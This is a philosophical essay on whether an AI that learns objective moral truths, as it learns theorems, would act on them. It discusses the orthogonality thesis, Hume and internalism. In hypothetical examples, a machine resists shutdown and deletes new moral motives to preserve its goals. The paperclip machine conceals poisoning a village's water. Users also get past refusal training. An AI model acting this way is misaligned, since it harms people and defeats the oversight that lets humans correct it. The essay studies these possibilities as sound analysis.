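# Why moral truths known like mathematical truths would still leave an agent's goals open

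## The comparison of moral with mathematical truth and the argument about AI built on it

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, if cruelty is wrong, it would still be wrong in a society where everyone approved of it. Philosophers have often explained this view by comparing morality to mathematics, where most people already accept such truths. Seven is a prime number, for example, and no vote or change of taste could alter that. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, traces the comparison back to Plato, who likened mathematical knowledge to knowledge of the Good.

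More recently, the comparison has appeared in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). If moral truths can be discovered as theorems can, then a superintelligence, an AI vastly superior to humans in intellect, should discover them, and some writers conclude that it would then act on them. This conclusion matters because much of the worry about advanced AI presupposes that a very capable machine could have bad or senseless goals. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that if a superintelligence necessarily has good goals, nobody needs to fear harm from it.

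### What moral and mathematical truths seem to have in common

Seven could not have failed to be prime, and this is true for everyone. Many philosophers think basic moral principles are necessary and universal in the same way. Whether Ann wronged Ben yesterday depends on what she did, but if her act was wrong, any act exactly like it in exactly similar circumstances would be wrong too. People can learn from observation how things are, but not how they must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* explains that Kant held that reason alone can establish moral truths, and that he connected this with their necessity and universality.

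Knowledge that does not rest on observation is a priori. In the encyclopedia's example, anyone who understands the sentence "all bachelors are unmarried" can see that it is true, but finding out whether all bachelors are untidy requires looking at some. Needing experience to acquire the concept of a bachelor does not make the first sentence any less a priori. The claim that 2 + 3 = 5 is also a priori, and some philosophers think substantial moral claims are too. As the philosopher Sarah McGrath remarks in a passage that Clarke-Doane quotes, nobody designs a crucial experiment to discover what people ought to do. Clarke-Doane adds that we have to see or hear about David hitting his friend to know that it happened, while reflection supplies the general link between an act of that kind and its being wrong.

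The philosopher Kit Fine makes the same point in *Modality and Tense* with a brain in a vat, whose experience of an outside world is mostly illusory. The brain has no hope of learning chemistry, and if ethics were like science, it should have no hope of acquiring moral wisdom either. Fine thinks this is the wrong result and that mathematics is the better model. That model especially suits non-naturalists, realists who hold that moral facts are not the kind of facts the natural sciences study. Very roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, non-naturalists think that moral philosophy is autonomous from those sciences.

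Critics of the comparison include James Rachels, who objected that mathematics has proofs and ethics has none. Clarke-Doane thinks this misdescribes mathematics. A proof shows only that a theorem follows from certain axioms, and anybody could lay down moral axioms and derive moral theorems from them. Not all mathematical axioms are obvious, either. Mathematicians accept the axiom of replacement in set theory (roughly, that applying a definable function to the members of a set yields another set) because it allows them to prove things they already find plausible. People defend moral principles in much the same way, adjusting general principles and particular judgements until the two fit. Mathematicians also disagree about foundations more than outsiders suppose. Edward Nelson, for example, rejected even the axiom that every natural number has a successor.

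A harder problem is explaining how human beliefs about numbers could be reliably correct, since numbers cause nothing. Hartry Field argued that if it seems impossible even in principle to explain this reliability, that tends to undermine the beliefs. Moral realists must likewise explain how moral beliefs could be reliable. Clarke-Doane tentatively answers that they are no worse off than realists about mathematics, and perhaps better off, since moral claims at least concern people and actions, which do cause things.

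He concedes in his closing remarks that moral judgement seems tied to motivation in a way that mathematical judgement is not. This concession matters most for the argument about AI. The more closely moral truths resemble theorems, the easier it is to believe that a very intelligent machine would discover them, and the harder it is to see why discovering them would change what the machine wants. Someone who replies that moral knowledge is special because it motivates is no longer relying on the comparison with mathematics.

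### Goals, reasons and intelligence

A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and is true or false accordingly. A desire inclines an agent to bring something about. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine without feelings could have desires. *Artificial Persons* (2026) discusses one account on which to desire an outcome may simply be to have a disposition to bring it about, whether or not any experience goes with it.

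In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagined an AI whose only final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is to calculate the decimal places of pi forever. It would also have instrumental goals, things it wants as means to that end. These would presumably include more processors and its own continued operation, since it couldn't calculate if someone switched it off.

Bostrom used cases like this to introduce the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any final goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly any point on the graph. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he means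 skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is less than many philosophers mean by rationality. The Humean theory of motivation, on which no belief alone produces a new final desire, supports the thesis, but Bostrom says explicitly that the thesis does not depend on it.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something, whether or not it moves anyone. Thin ice on a lake is a reason for a skater to stay off it, even if she does not know the ice is thin, or knows and does not care.

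### The convergence argument

The argument that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and therefore act on it (the convergence argument) needs five premises.

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion.
2. An agent can come to know these truths by reasoning.
3. A superintelligence would come to know them.
4. Whoever knows them acquires some motive to act on them.
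5. That motive outweighs the agent's other goals, and it lasts.

Conclusion: a superintelligence would act well.

Published versions tend to be shorter. Dung discusses one that he credits to Olle Häggström, which assumes that moral realism is true, that moral scepticism (the view that nobody can know moral truths) is false, and that moral internalism is true. Internalism here is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. These assumptions correspond to premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 3 then follows, because a superintelligence would surely know whatever moral truths are knowable. Premise 5 has no counterpart, a gap that is easy to miss because "motivated to act morally" sounds so much like "will act morally". A thief with a bad conscience has some motivation not to steal, but steals anyway.

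None of these assumptions is eccentric. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of the nature and status of moral claims) accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. These percentages don't show how many hold both views. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so the group that accepts all the assumptions may be rather small.

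Premise 3 goes further than premise 2, because an agent can be able to prove a theorem without having proved it, and an agent with no interest in ethics might never study it. Bostrom gives this as one way his thesis could hold even if some beliefs did motivate on their own, since a highly intelligent agent might not have those beliefs. The usual defence of premise 3, which Dung finds in Müller and Cannon, is that moral reasoning uses the same abilities as other reasoning, so a system better than humans at everything else should be better at moral reasoning too.

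Premise 5 contains two claims. The first is that a stronger existing goal can outweigh a new moral motive. If the pi-calculating machine acquired some inclination to help people but its older goal were stronger, it would go on calculating. Bostrom notes that a strong enough standing desire could keep an agent on any course. The second claim is that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A machine that could edit itself, and whose older goal still dominated, might therefore remove a new moral motive.

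The first three premises are all open to dispute, but we can grant them for the sake of argument. An objection that began by denying moral truth would not persuade a realist. A gap at premise 4 or 5 is as much a problem for realists as for anyone else, and those two premises take the argument from an agent discovering moral truths to the agent caring about them.

### A theorem for humans, machines and extraterrestrials

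*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, November 2026) offers a current version of the argument. Sekatskaya contends that developers cannot secure good behaviour from advanced AI by force, and she considers other ways humans and machines might come to share values. In one, which she calls natural alignment, an AI holds the right values because it has discovered them. She writes as a functionalist, defining mental states by their causal roles, so for her an AI has beliefs and desires if its internal states play the same roles as human ones.

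She starts from mathematics, where a correct proof is correct whoever produces it, so a human mathematician, an AI and a visitor from another planet should all arrive at the same theorem. If moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that people and AI systems will agree about morality too. She claims no more than that because, even if moral values are real, it remains an open question what they are and how anyone, human or machine, discovers them. Her doubt is therefore about premises 2 and 3.

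Sekatskaya adds that recognising an obligation does not necessitate acting on it. People often break moral laws, unlike physical laws, which nobody can break. She thinks they have to be able to, since praise and blame make sense only for agents who could have done the wrong thing. She argues from free will and does not appeal to Hume.

Sekatskaya's conclusion is hard to reconcile with this caution. She writes that, given AI agency and objective moral truth, an AI will depart from human values only in so far as the human list of values fails to match the objective one. But a free agent who can recognise an obligation and flout it could also depart from a perfectly correct list. She seems to rule this out by supposing that the AI is a genuine moral agent, whose fundamental duty is to pursue the good. However, an agent who flouts an obligation has that duty too. Her conclusion requires that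 the AI does its duty, and neither the analogy with theorems nor the remarks about freedom give a reason to expect that.

An AI that did its duty would not necessarily be obedient either. On Sekatskaya's view, it would have an obligation to disobey its designers if it found that their list contradicted the objective one.

Sekatskaya also discusses whether good motives last, though here she means a moral sense that an AI acquires from human culture and training, not from discovering moral facts. An AI that can rewrite its own weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, could delete this moral sense. Sekatskaya compares this to a pill that would stop people caring about babies. Decent people would refuse the pill even if offered a reward, and she thinks an AI that identified wholeheartedly with its values would likewise refuse to delete them. She may well be right, but this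 doesn't explain how an indifferent agent would start to care. She does not rest her hopes on moral discovery, and her main proposal is a social contract that gives AI systems legal rights in return for cooperation.

### Three questions to keep apart

Sekatskaya also writes that any rational agent might recognise objective moral laws as "binding". That word can mix up three questions: whether the agent knows that an act is wrong, whether it has a reason not to do it, and whether the knowledge or the reason motivates it.

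Suppose a shopkeeper has overcharged a customer by mistake. He already has a reason to repay the money, though he does not know it and nothing inclines him to. When he checks the receipts, he learns of the reason, but the reason itself stays the same. Whether he will repay the money is a further question. Most people would feel some pull to do so, and internalists hold that he cannot sincerely judge that he ought to repay without feeling it. They may be right, but their claim is about how moral judgement bears on motivation, and nobody can state or assess it without first distinguishing the two.

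Dung distinguishes between knowing moral truths and being motivated by them in machines. The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that answers the question of what it ought to do better than anyone, and writes excellent ethics papers, but does not care. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is an essay from the research organisation Forethought on whether people with superintelligent advisers would come to agree about ethics. It likewise treats reaching the correct view and being motivated to act on it as separate requirements, because people might have no interest in acting on the results of their reflection.

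The essay also separates two ways of wanting to do good. Alice may want to help the poor, and believe that this is best, yet have no inclination to change course if she learned that something else was better. Or she may want to do whatever is best, and so change course whenever she learns that something else is better. An AI with the second desire would act on its moral knowledge because it already wanted to do whatever is best. The convergence argument, however, has to work for a superintelligence whatever it wanted at the start.

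## What learning a theorem changes in an agent

David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains the classic argument that learning a truth, however certain, would not change an agent's final goals.

### Hume on reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason alone never motivates an action. He uses "reason" to mean the ability to find out what is true, and "passions" to mean desires, aversions and emotions.

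1. Reasoning either proves relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers matters of fact, chiefly what causes what.
2. Proofs affect action only by improving beliefs about causes and effects.
3. Beliefs about causes and effects affect action only if the agent already cares about the causes or the effects.

Conclusion: reasoning alone never moves an agent to act.

Hume supports the second step with the example of a merchant who adds up his accounts. The merchant wants the total because it tells him what single sum will pay for all the items. If he had no debts to pay and nothing to buy, he would have no use for the total. For the third step, Hume points out that people pursue what they expect to enjoy, avoid what they expect to be painful, and extend these attitudes to whatever causes the pleasure or pain. Reason directs an impulse that comes from elsewhere, so if someone is indifferent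 to both a cause and its effect, learning that they are connected gives her no inclination to act.

Hume concludes that reason cannot resist a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. He also thinks a passion cannot contradict reason. Someone who longs for a fruit because she thinks it delicious will stop longing for it when she learns that it isn't, but her mistake was in the belief. Preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger need not involve any mistaken belief, so Hume says it is not contrary to reason.

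Hume's argument that passions cannot be true or false is weak as it stands. He claims that anger, like a person's height, doesn't refer to anything else, although people are usually angry at someone. But his conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. A farmer's desire for rain is about rain, and a dry day doesn't make the desire false.

### Knowing virtue and conforming the will to it

Hume applies this to ethics in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He complains that some philosophers have spread the opinion that morality can be as certain as geometry or algebra, although nobody has taken a single step toward proving it. His best-known reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls the Influence Argument, is that moral distinctions influence what people do and reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

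A realist can avoid this problem by denying that moral truths influence anyone on their own. Moral truths would then be like theorems, and people would act on them because they also want to be good. This position is respectable, but it gives up premise 4 of the convergence argument.

Hume has a less famous argument that bears more directly on AI, because it grants his opponents that eternal moral relations exist. His opponents held that the same measures of right and wrong bind every rational being, and that they guide God's will at least as strongly as they guide human wills. Hume answers that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it," so his opponents must also prove a connection between the moral relations and the will. That connection must be so necessary that it influences every well-disposed mind, however immense the other differences between minds. Defenders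 of the convergence argument must prove even more, since they cannot assume that the superintelligence is well disposed.

Hume thinks nobody could prove by reflection that there is a connection between perceiving a moral truth and being moved by it, because the connection is one of cause and effect, and people learn about causes only from experience. He adds that they should never assume a cause has an effect beyond what experience supports. Most people who judge an act wrong feel some reluctance to do it, but this is evidence about people, and much weaker evidence about a mind that evolution did not produce.

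According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, scholars heatedly debate what Hume meant by his main claims and how he argued for them. Modern defenders of the Humean theory of motivation therefore tend to make their own arguments for it.

### Direction of fit

In her 1957 book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record may end up identical. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the record says butter and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the record, which is supposed to fit the world, and a desire is like the list, which the man's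 shopping is supposed to fit.

*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) builds an argument on this difference. The argument concerns motivating reasons, the states of mind that lead someone to act, not normative reasons. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and such a state is a desire. So every motivating reason includes a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

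Smith also stated the difference without the metaphor, in a passage that the philosopher Bromwich quotes. Roughly, a belief tends to disappear when the believer perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to survive the perception that it is unmet and leads the person to do something about it. Someone who believes that it is raining stops believing it on seeing a dry street, but a farmer who wants rain still wants it on seeing a dry field, and may start to irrigate.

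Smith's claim that every action involves a desire leaves open where desires come from. Learning that an act is wrong might produce a new desire not to do it, and anyone who then refrained would still be acting on a desire. To block the convergence argument, a Humean also has to explain how desires arise. Neil Sinhababu, in a 2009 defence of the theory that he describes as stronger than Smith's, holds that reasoning can change a desire as its conclusion only if a desire is already among its premises.

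### An agent that values only paperclips

Suppose a machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It expects plan A to yield 1,000 paperclips and plan B 900, so it chooses A. Then it proves a theorem about cutting wire, which shows that B wastes less wire than it had thought and would yield 1,100. The machine switches to B, but its goal has not changed. Like the merchant's total, the theorem corrected its estimate of something it already cared about.

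In the choice between 1,000 and 900 paperclips, the machine could learn that plan A is wrong because it would poison a village's water, and be as certain of this as it is that seven is prime. It would still choose A, because it ranks plans only by the number of paperclips they make, and learning that A is wrong doesn't change that number.

The discovery might matter indirectly. If the machine expected outraged villagers to seize a quarter of its output, A would yield only 750 and it would choose B. But then it would be responding to the threat of seizure, and would go back to A if it found a way to hide the poisoning.

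For wrongness to count in itself, the machine's goals need another term. Let *w* be the penalty that it attaches to doing wrong, measured in paperclips, and let *p* be its credence that A is wrong, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). B harms nobody. Plan A is then worth 1,000 − *wp*, and the machine prefers B only if

*wp* > 100.

*w* has to be more than 100 if the agent is certain that A is wrong, and more than 200 if it thinks the chances are even.

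| Penalty *w* | Credence *p* | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 900 | A |
| 50 | 1 | 950 | 900 | A |
| 150 | 1 | 850 | 900 | B |
| 150 | 0.5 | 925 | 900 | A |
| 250 | 0.5 | 875 | 900 | B |

Knowledge gives the machine *p*, but the convergence argument depends on *w*. When *w* is zero, no amount of moral knowledge makes a difference, since zero times anything is zero. With a penalty of 50, the machine has some moral motivation but still poisons the water, which is the gap at premise 5. A penalty that is large enough today also may not stay large enough. If the factory grew a thousandfold and the difference between the plans grew to 100,000 paperclips, a penalty of 150 would no longer change the machine's choice.

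The penalty also affects whether the machine would study ethics at all. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves an agent's choices, so, as Bostrom notes, information that never affects a decision is worth nothing in these models. With a penalty of 150 and even chances, the machine would choose A, which is worth 925 to it. If it could learn the moral truth first, it would choose B (900) half the time and A (1,000) the other half, averaging 950. It would therefore give up as many as 25 paperclips to learn the truth. With a penalty of zero it would give up none, except perhaps to predict how people who do care about morality will behave.

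Some philosophers think moral beliefs motivate by themselves, which would mean *p* could not rise while *w* stayed at zero. If they are right, the machine in this example could not exist.

### The pebble-sorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a fable by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), makes a similar point. It describes a species that cares most about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, but cannot say what makes a heap correct. Its members approve of heaps of 23 and 29. A leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more like it, until later generations came to feel that 91 was wrong and scattered them all. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

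The reader gradually realises that the correct heaps are the prime ones. Biko's 91 is 7 × 13, and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

In Yudkowsky's fable, the pebble-sorters then set out to build AI. A few worry that it might favour heaps of 8, but most find this absurd because they think a superintelligence would see which heaps are correct. They expect that even a machine built to make heaps of 91 would notice the error and rewrite its own goal. Any competent machine could factor 91, but if it wanted heaps of 91, it would keep making them. One reader commented that the fable's human readers can also tell that 8 is an incorrect number, and asked whether they will now devote their lives to sorting pebbles.

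Learning the factors of 1,957 ended a war because both countries already cared about whether heaps were correct. A human who learns the same factors learns just as much arithmetic but doesn't change what she does. More generally, a theorem changes what an agent does when the agent's goals are already about the theorem's subject, or depend on it as the merchant's goals depend on his total.

Realists may object that the fable is rigged, since sorting pebbles, unlike avoiding cruelty, is pointless. But the pebble-sorters also find their heaps the most important thing in the world, and are just as sure that any intelligent mind would agree. The fable does leave open whether wrongness differs from primeness in some way that makes knowing about it motivating.

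Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a newer version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about aliens who care how many stones are in their nests. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *iabied misc discussion thread*, they add that most other species would probably not choose homes with a large prime number of stones, since there are so many other things to want. This claim is about how likely other species are to share the aliens' goal, whereas the paperclip machine shows only that a mind without a shared goal is possible.

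### Is direction of fit more than a metaphor?

Some cases are awkward for Smith's test. A conspiracy theorist's belief may survive any amount of contrary evidence, and people often stop wanting what they find they cannot have. Smith describes only tendencies, so he can allow for exceptions, but philosophers have looked for alternatives. *A State of Besire* (2021) contrasts his account with normative ones, which concern what beliefs and desires ought to do or aim at. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends a normative account. On such an account, the conspiracy theorist's belief is defective because it does not match the facts, whereas nothing is wrong with a farmer's desire for rain in a drought. Normative accounts are closer to Anscombe's question of where the mistake lies, but they explain less about what a belief can cause.

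Smith's test compares a belief and a desire with the same content, such as that it is raining. But the content of a moral belief is that A is wrong, while the content of a moral motive is that one is not to do A. The test does not rule out a single state that responds to evidence about whether A is wrong and also inclines its owner against doing A. Philip Pettit's early reply, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), likewise concluded that Smith's arguments did not settle the dispute in the Humeans' favour.

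Humeans can also make their theory too easy to defend. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Smith's article point out that he widens "desire" to "pro-attitude" to include states such as hopes and wishes. If anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every act has a desire behind it by definition, and we can't use the theory to work out whether learning a moral truth produces a new pro-attitude.

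A Humean can concede that the direction-of-fit argument is not a proof and still use the example of the paperclip machine. The machine has accurate beliefs about wrongness, but its choices do not depend on them. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible has to explain what rules it out.

### People who come to care by learning

Learning does seem to give people new final desires. Suppose a student who does not care about cows takes a job on a dairy farm to pay her rent. She learns how cows behave when farmers take their calves away, and she comes to care about cows for their own sake.

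Humeans usually reply that she already cared about suffering and has discovered that cows suffer. Hume thought such desires were easy to overlook because some passions, including benevolence and a general desire for good, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

This reply is a little too convenient, because a Humean can suppose that an older desire lay behind any new final desire. Hume himself says that people know the calm passions more by their effects than by feeling them. If two students learn the same facts and only one comes to care, the Humean will attribute the difference to their earlier desires, while an opponent may say that one of them reasoned better.

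Humeans can also reply that Sinhababu's principle concerns only desires reached by reasoning. Months among cows could change the student without her inferring anything, as falling in love or taking a drug might. A Humean can therefore accept that learning sometimes causes new final goals. In that case, though, the effect depends on the learner. For example, reading about cruelty makes some people compassionate and leads others to enjoy it.

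Cases like the student's don't settle the dispute about human motivation. But the convergence argument fails if even one kind of mind can learn moral truths without coming to care about them.

### Systems that learn facts and values together

The paperclip calculation keeps *p* and *w* separate, but a trained neural network may not. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real intelligence cannot keep knowledge and values apart. An agent that tried to examine every possible course of action before evaluating any would never finish. A chess game with about 30 moves available at each of about 60 turns has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Researchers call this the frame problem. Heylighen says animals get round it because evolution shaped their perception to pick out what matters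 to them.

Heylighen thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid this problem because they learn from human writing, which contains both facts and values. An LLM that continues a text plausibly will therefore tend to continue it ethically. He says there is zero probability that an LLM asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to LLMs.

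The frame problem shows that an agent needs some method for deciding what is relevant, but the method doesn't have to be moral. Chess programs beat the best human players by searching a small part of the possible sequences of moves, guided by an estimate of who is winning. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips could likewise ignore whatever has no bearing on paperclips.

The Humean distinction between belief and desire also doesn't require the two to be stored separately. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a single metal strip both responds to the temperature and switches the heating on and off. The temperature it registers is still distinct from the temperature it maintains, and turning the dial changes only the second directly. The equivalent test is harder with a trained network. If the network chooses B, an observer learns only that *wp* is more than 100, which could mean strong conviction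 and modest concern or the reverse. To tell these apart, the observer has to vary the evidence that A is wrong, or the network's training, and see what changes. If no such test could separate conviction from concern in some network, the calculation would describe that network poorly.

Heylighen's own remarks about safety suggest that moral knowledge and behaviour do separate. He says that developers must teach LLMs to refuse harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and that users can sometimes get round this training. A user who succeeds changes what the model does, but presumably leaves its knowledge of the ethics of bombs much the same.

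Even if Heylighen is right about LLMs, their good behaviour would come from their training text, not from discovering moral truths. An LLM trained on the pebble-sorters' writings would presumably recommend prime heaps. Heylighen also accepts that knowing how to solve problems does not give a system goals of its own, and says that an LLM's goals come from its users. He means this to reassure readers that AI will not seek power, but it is equally a reason not to expect a system to become good by knowing more.

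## Whether judging an act wrong must move the judge

The paperclip machine was certain that plan A was wrong but attached no penalty to it. Many philosophers think this description makes no sense. On their view, a machine that gives an act's wrongness no weight does not judge the act wrong, even if it writes "A is wrong" in every report. If they are right, premise 4 of the convergence argument is true more or less by definition.

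### Versions of internalism

*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) gives the simplest form of motivational internalism, which says that, necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Judging here is a state of mind, so a hypocrite who condemns lying insincerely is not a counterexample. Nor is a thief who steals despite a bad conscience, because the view requires only some motivation. But since the connection is supposed to be necessary, internalism would be false if there could be someone whose moral judgements didn't motivate her at all, even if every human who ever lived had been somewhat motivated by theirs.

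Motivational externalism is the view that someone could judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. Externalists can agree that almost everyone who judges an act wrong is reluctant to do it. They explain the reluctance by what people are like (most want to be decent, or at least to seem decent) rather than by what a moral judgement is.

Ordinary observation makes internalism attractive. If a man said that eating meat was wrong but ordered steak every night without unease, his friends would doubt that he meant it. People's motives also tend to change with their judgements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), someone who thinks she ought to keep a promise rather than help a stranger usually feels drawn to keep it. If she comes to think that helping the stranger matters more, she usually feels drawn to do that instead.

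J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato a much stronger version of internalism, in which anyone who knows the Good will pursue it whatever else she wants. That is why Plato would trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power. The philosopher-king is a human counterpart of the superintelligence in the convergence argument. According to the encyclopedia, however, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping a moral requirement produces a motive that overrides all others. Without that idea, internalism supports premise 4 but not premise 5.

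Many internalists have given up even the simple version, because illness and exhaustion seem able to remove a moral motive altogether. Conditional internalists hold that moral judgement necessarily motivates people who meet some further condition. Björklund and colleagues describe three popular candidates for this condition: being psychologically normal, practically rational, or morally perceptive (able to see what a situation calls for).

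Deferred internalism is meant for a different kind of case. Suppose a woman works among the sick and poor for twenty years, concludes that she has done enough, and loses all inclination to go on, though she still judges that she ought to. She seems neither insincere nor ill. Deferred internalists say her judgement still counts as a moral one because it is connected with other judgements that did come with motivation, which may be her own earlier ones or, on some versions, those of her community.

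Philosophers often call moral motivation "defeasible", a word that covers both a thief whose greed outweighs his conscience and a patient who has no moral motivation left. Simple internalists can accept the first case but not the second.

| Version of internalism | What goes with judging that one ought to act | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding | A motive stronger than any other | Someone who knowingly does wrong |
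| Simple (unconditional) | Some motive | Someone, however ill, with no motive |
| Conditional | Some motive, if the judge is normal, rational or perceptive | Someone who meets the condition and has no motive |
| Deferred | Some motive, or connected judgements that come with one | Someone with no motive and no such background |

### Smith's three claims

Michael Smith, who gave the argument from direction of fit, built his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* around three claims that look plausible separately but not together. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates them. Slightly simplified, they are:

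1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges that it is right to do something is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
3. An agent is motivated to do something only if she has a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are distinct states.

The third claim is the Humean theory of motivation. If beliefs and desires are distinct, either should be able to occur without the other. On the first claim, a moral judgement is a belief, so someone should be able to make one without having a suitable desire, and so without being motivated. But the second claim rules this out.

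The main camps in metaethics each give up one of three claims and keep the other two. A. J. Ayer denied that moral judgements express beliefs, Philippa Foot denied that they necessarily motivate, and John McDowell denied that motivation always needs a separate desire.

Smith thinks the claims only appear to conflict. In his book he argued that moral judgements are beliefs about what we would want if we were fully rational, and that a rational person who believes she would want something under that condition will come to want it. Whether rationality can produce desires in this way is a separate question. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that his earlier book failed to vindicate ordinary morality in the way he had attempted, but he still regards the three claims as the central problem of metaethics.

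### The dilemma for the comparison with mathematics

This problem does not arise for numbers, because the mathematical version of Smith's second claim is false. The judgement that seven is prime expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact, but nobody thinks it necessarily motivates anyone. When people act on arithmetic, they do so as Hume's merchant does, because the answer helps them get something they want.

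If moral judgements affect motivation only as judgements about prime numbers do, they will move a mind only if it also has a separate motive, such as a wish to be good. If moral judgements necessarily motivate, they differ from mathematical judgements in the respect that matters to the convergence argument.

A realist can take the second option and say that moral truths are objective and discoverable by reflection, as theorems are, but that they also motivate whoever discovers them, which theorems do not. This position is consistent, but premise 4 then needs its own argument. The obvious places to look for one are philosophers' answers to Smith's problem.

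### Expressivism

Expressivists accept that moral judgements necessarily motivate and conclude that these judgements are not ordinary beliefs. On their view, to judge cruelty wrong is to be against it, and someone who is against cruelty already has some inclination to avoid and oppose it. Ayer held that a person who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money", and that the word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. The judgement needs no further link to a motive because it expresses one.

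Expressivists can easily explain why moral judgments motivate people, but they have more trouble explaining how moral words work in logical arguments. In the 1960s Peter Geach pointed out that people also use moral words in sentences where they express no attitude. Someone can accept "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without being against lying. If she then comes to accept "Lying is wrong", she can infer that getting her brother to lie is wrong, but the inference is valid only if "wrong" means the same in both sentences. Mathematical conditionals, such as those beginning "If 91 is prime", raise no comparable difficulty. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have developed elaborate replies, but philosophers still disagree about whether any succeeds.

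Expressivism doesn't help the convergence argument even if the replies succeed, because it secures the link between moral judgment and motivation by giving up the kind of fact that a superintelligence was supposed to discover. An AI indifferent to cruelty would not have overlooked anything in the way that Biko overlooked the factors of 91. Expressivists can still sincerely call its indifference a terrible mistake, but they would be expressing their own opposition to cruelty, which the AI could understand without sharing.

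### Beliefs that motivate by themselves

Thomas Nagel and McDowell hold that moral judgments are beliefs, and they reject Hume's view that beliefs can move us only with the help of a separate desire. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel begins with prudence. Suppose a traveller who has just had dinner packs a sandwich because she will be hungry on tomorrow's train. She isn't hungry now, so her belief about tomorrow seems to move her. A Humean will say that she must also have a present desire for her own future comfort. Nagel agrees that we can credit her with this desire, but he thinks we do so only because the belief moved her, so the desire need not be a further cause that existed beforehand. He argues that people can be moved in a similar way by recognising that others are just as real as they are.

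Humeans object that people with the same moral belief often behave differently. Some people who believe that giving to famine relief is a duty write a cheque to Oxfam, and others feel no inclination to. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau replies that the others either differ in their other beliefs or have motives that compete with the one their moral belief produced. He may be right, but his reply would fit almost any behaviour, much as the Humean's appeal to unnoticed desires would.

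Shafer-Landau gives the example of a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, works half-heartedly for a year, and then discovers over a summer that she loves carpentry. He says that if she never wanted to be a lawyer, her false belief about her desires took her to law school. But according to the encyclopedia, she may well have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or may have wanted to please her parents. Either desire would explain why she enrolled, so the example does not force anyone to abandon Hume's view that belief cannot motivate without desire.

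McDowell's account is more ambitious. Suppose a kind person and an unkind one both visit a grieving friend, who says very little. The kind visitor sees the silence as a need for company and stays. McDowell thinks that seeing the situation this way is enough to explain why she stays, without adding a separate desire to be kind. The unkind visitor takes the silence for a hint and leaves. On McDowell's view, he isn't moved to stay because there is something about the situation he doesn't know.

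If McDowell is right, premise 4 is true, at least of this sort of knowledge, but the comparison with mathematics looks much weaker. People can check a proof without being kind or well brought up. If moral knowledge requires a sensibility that people acquire by growing up among decent people, great intelligence doesn't guarantee it. McDowell's view therefore undercuts the usual defence of premise 3, that moral reasoning uses the same abilities as other reasoning.

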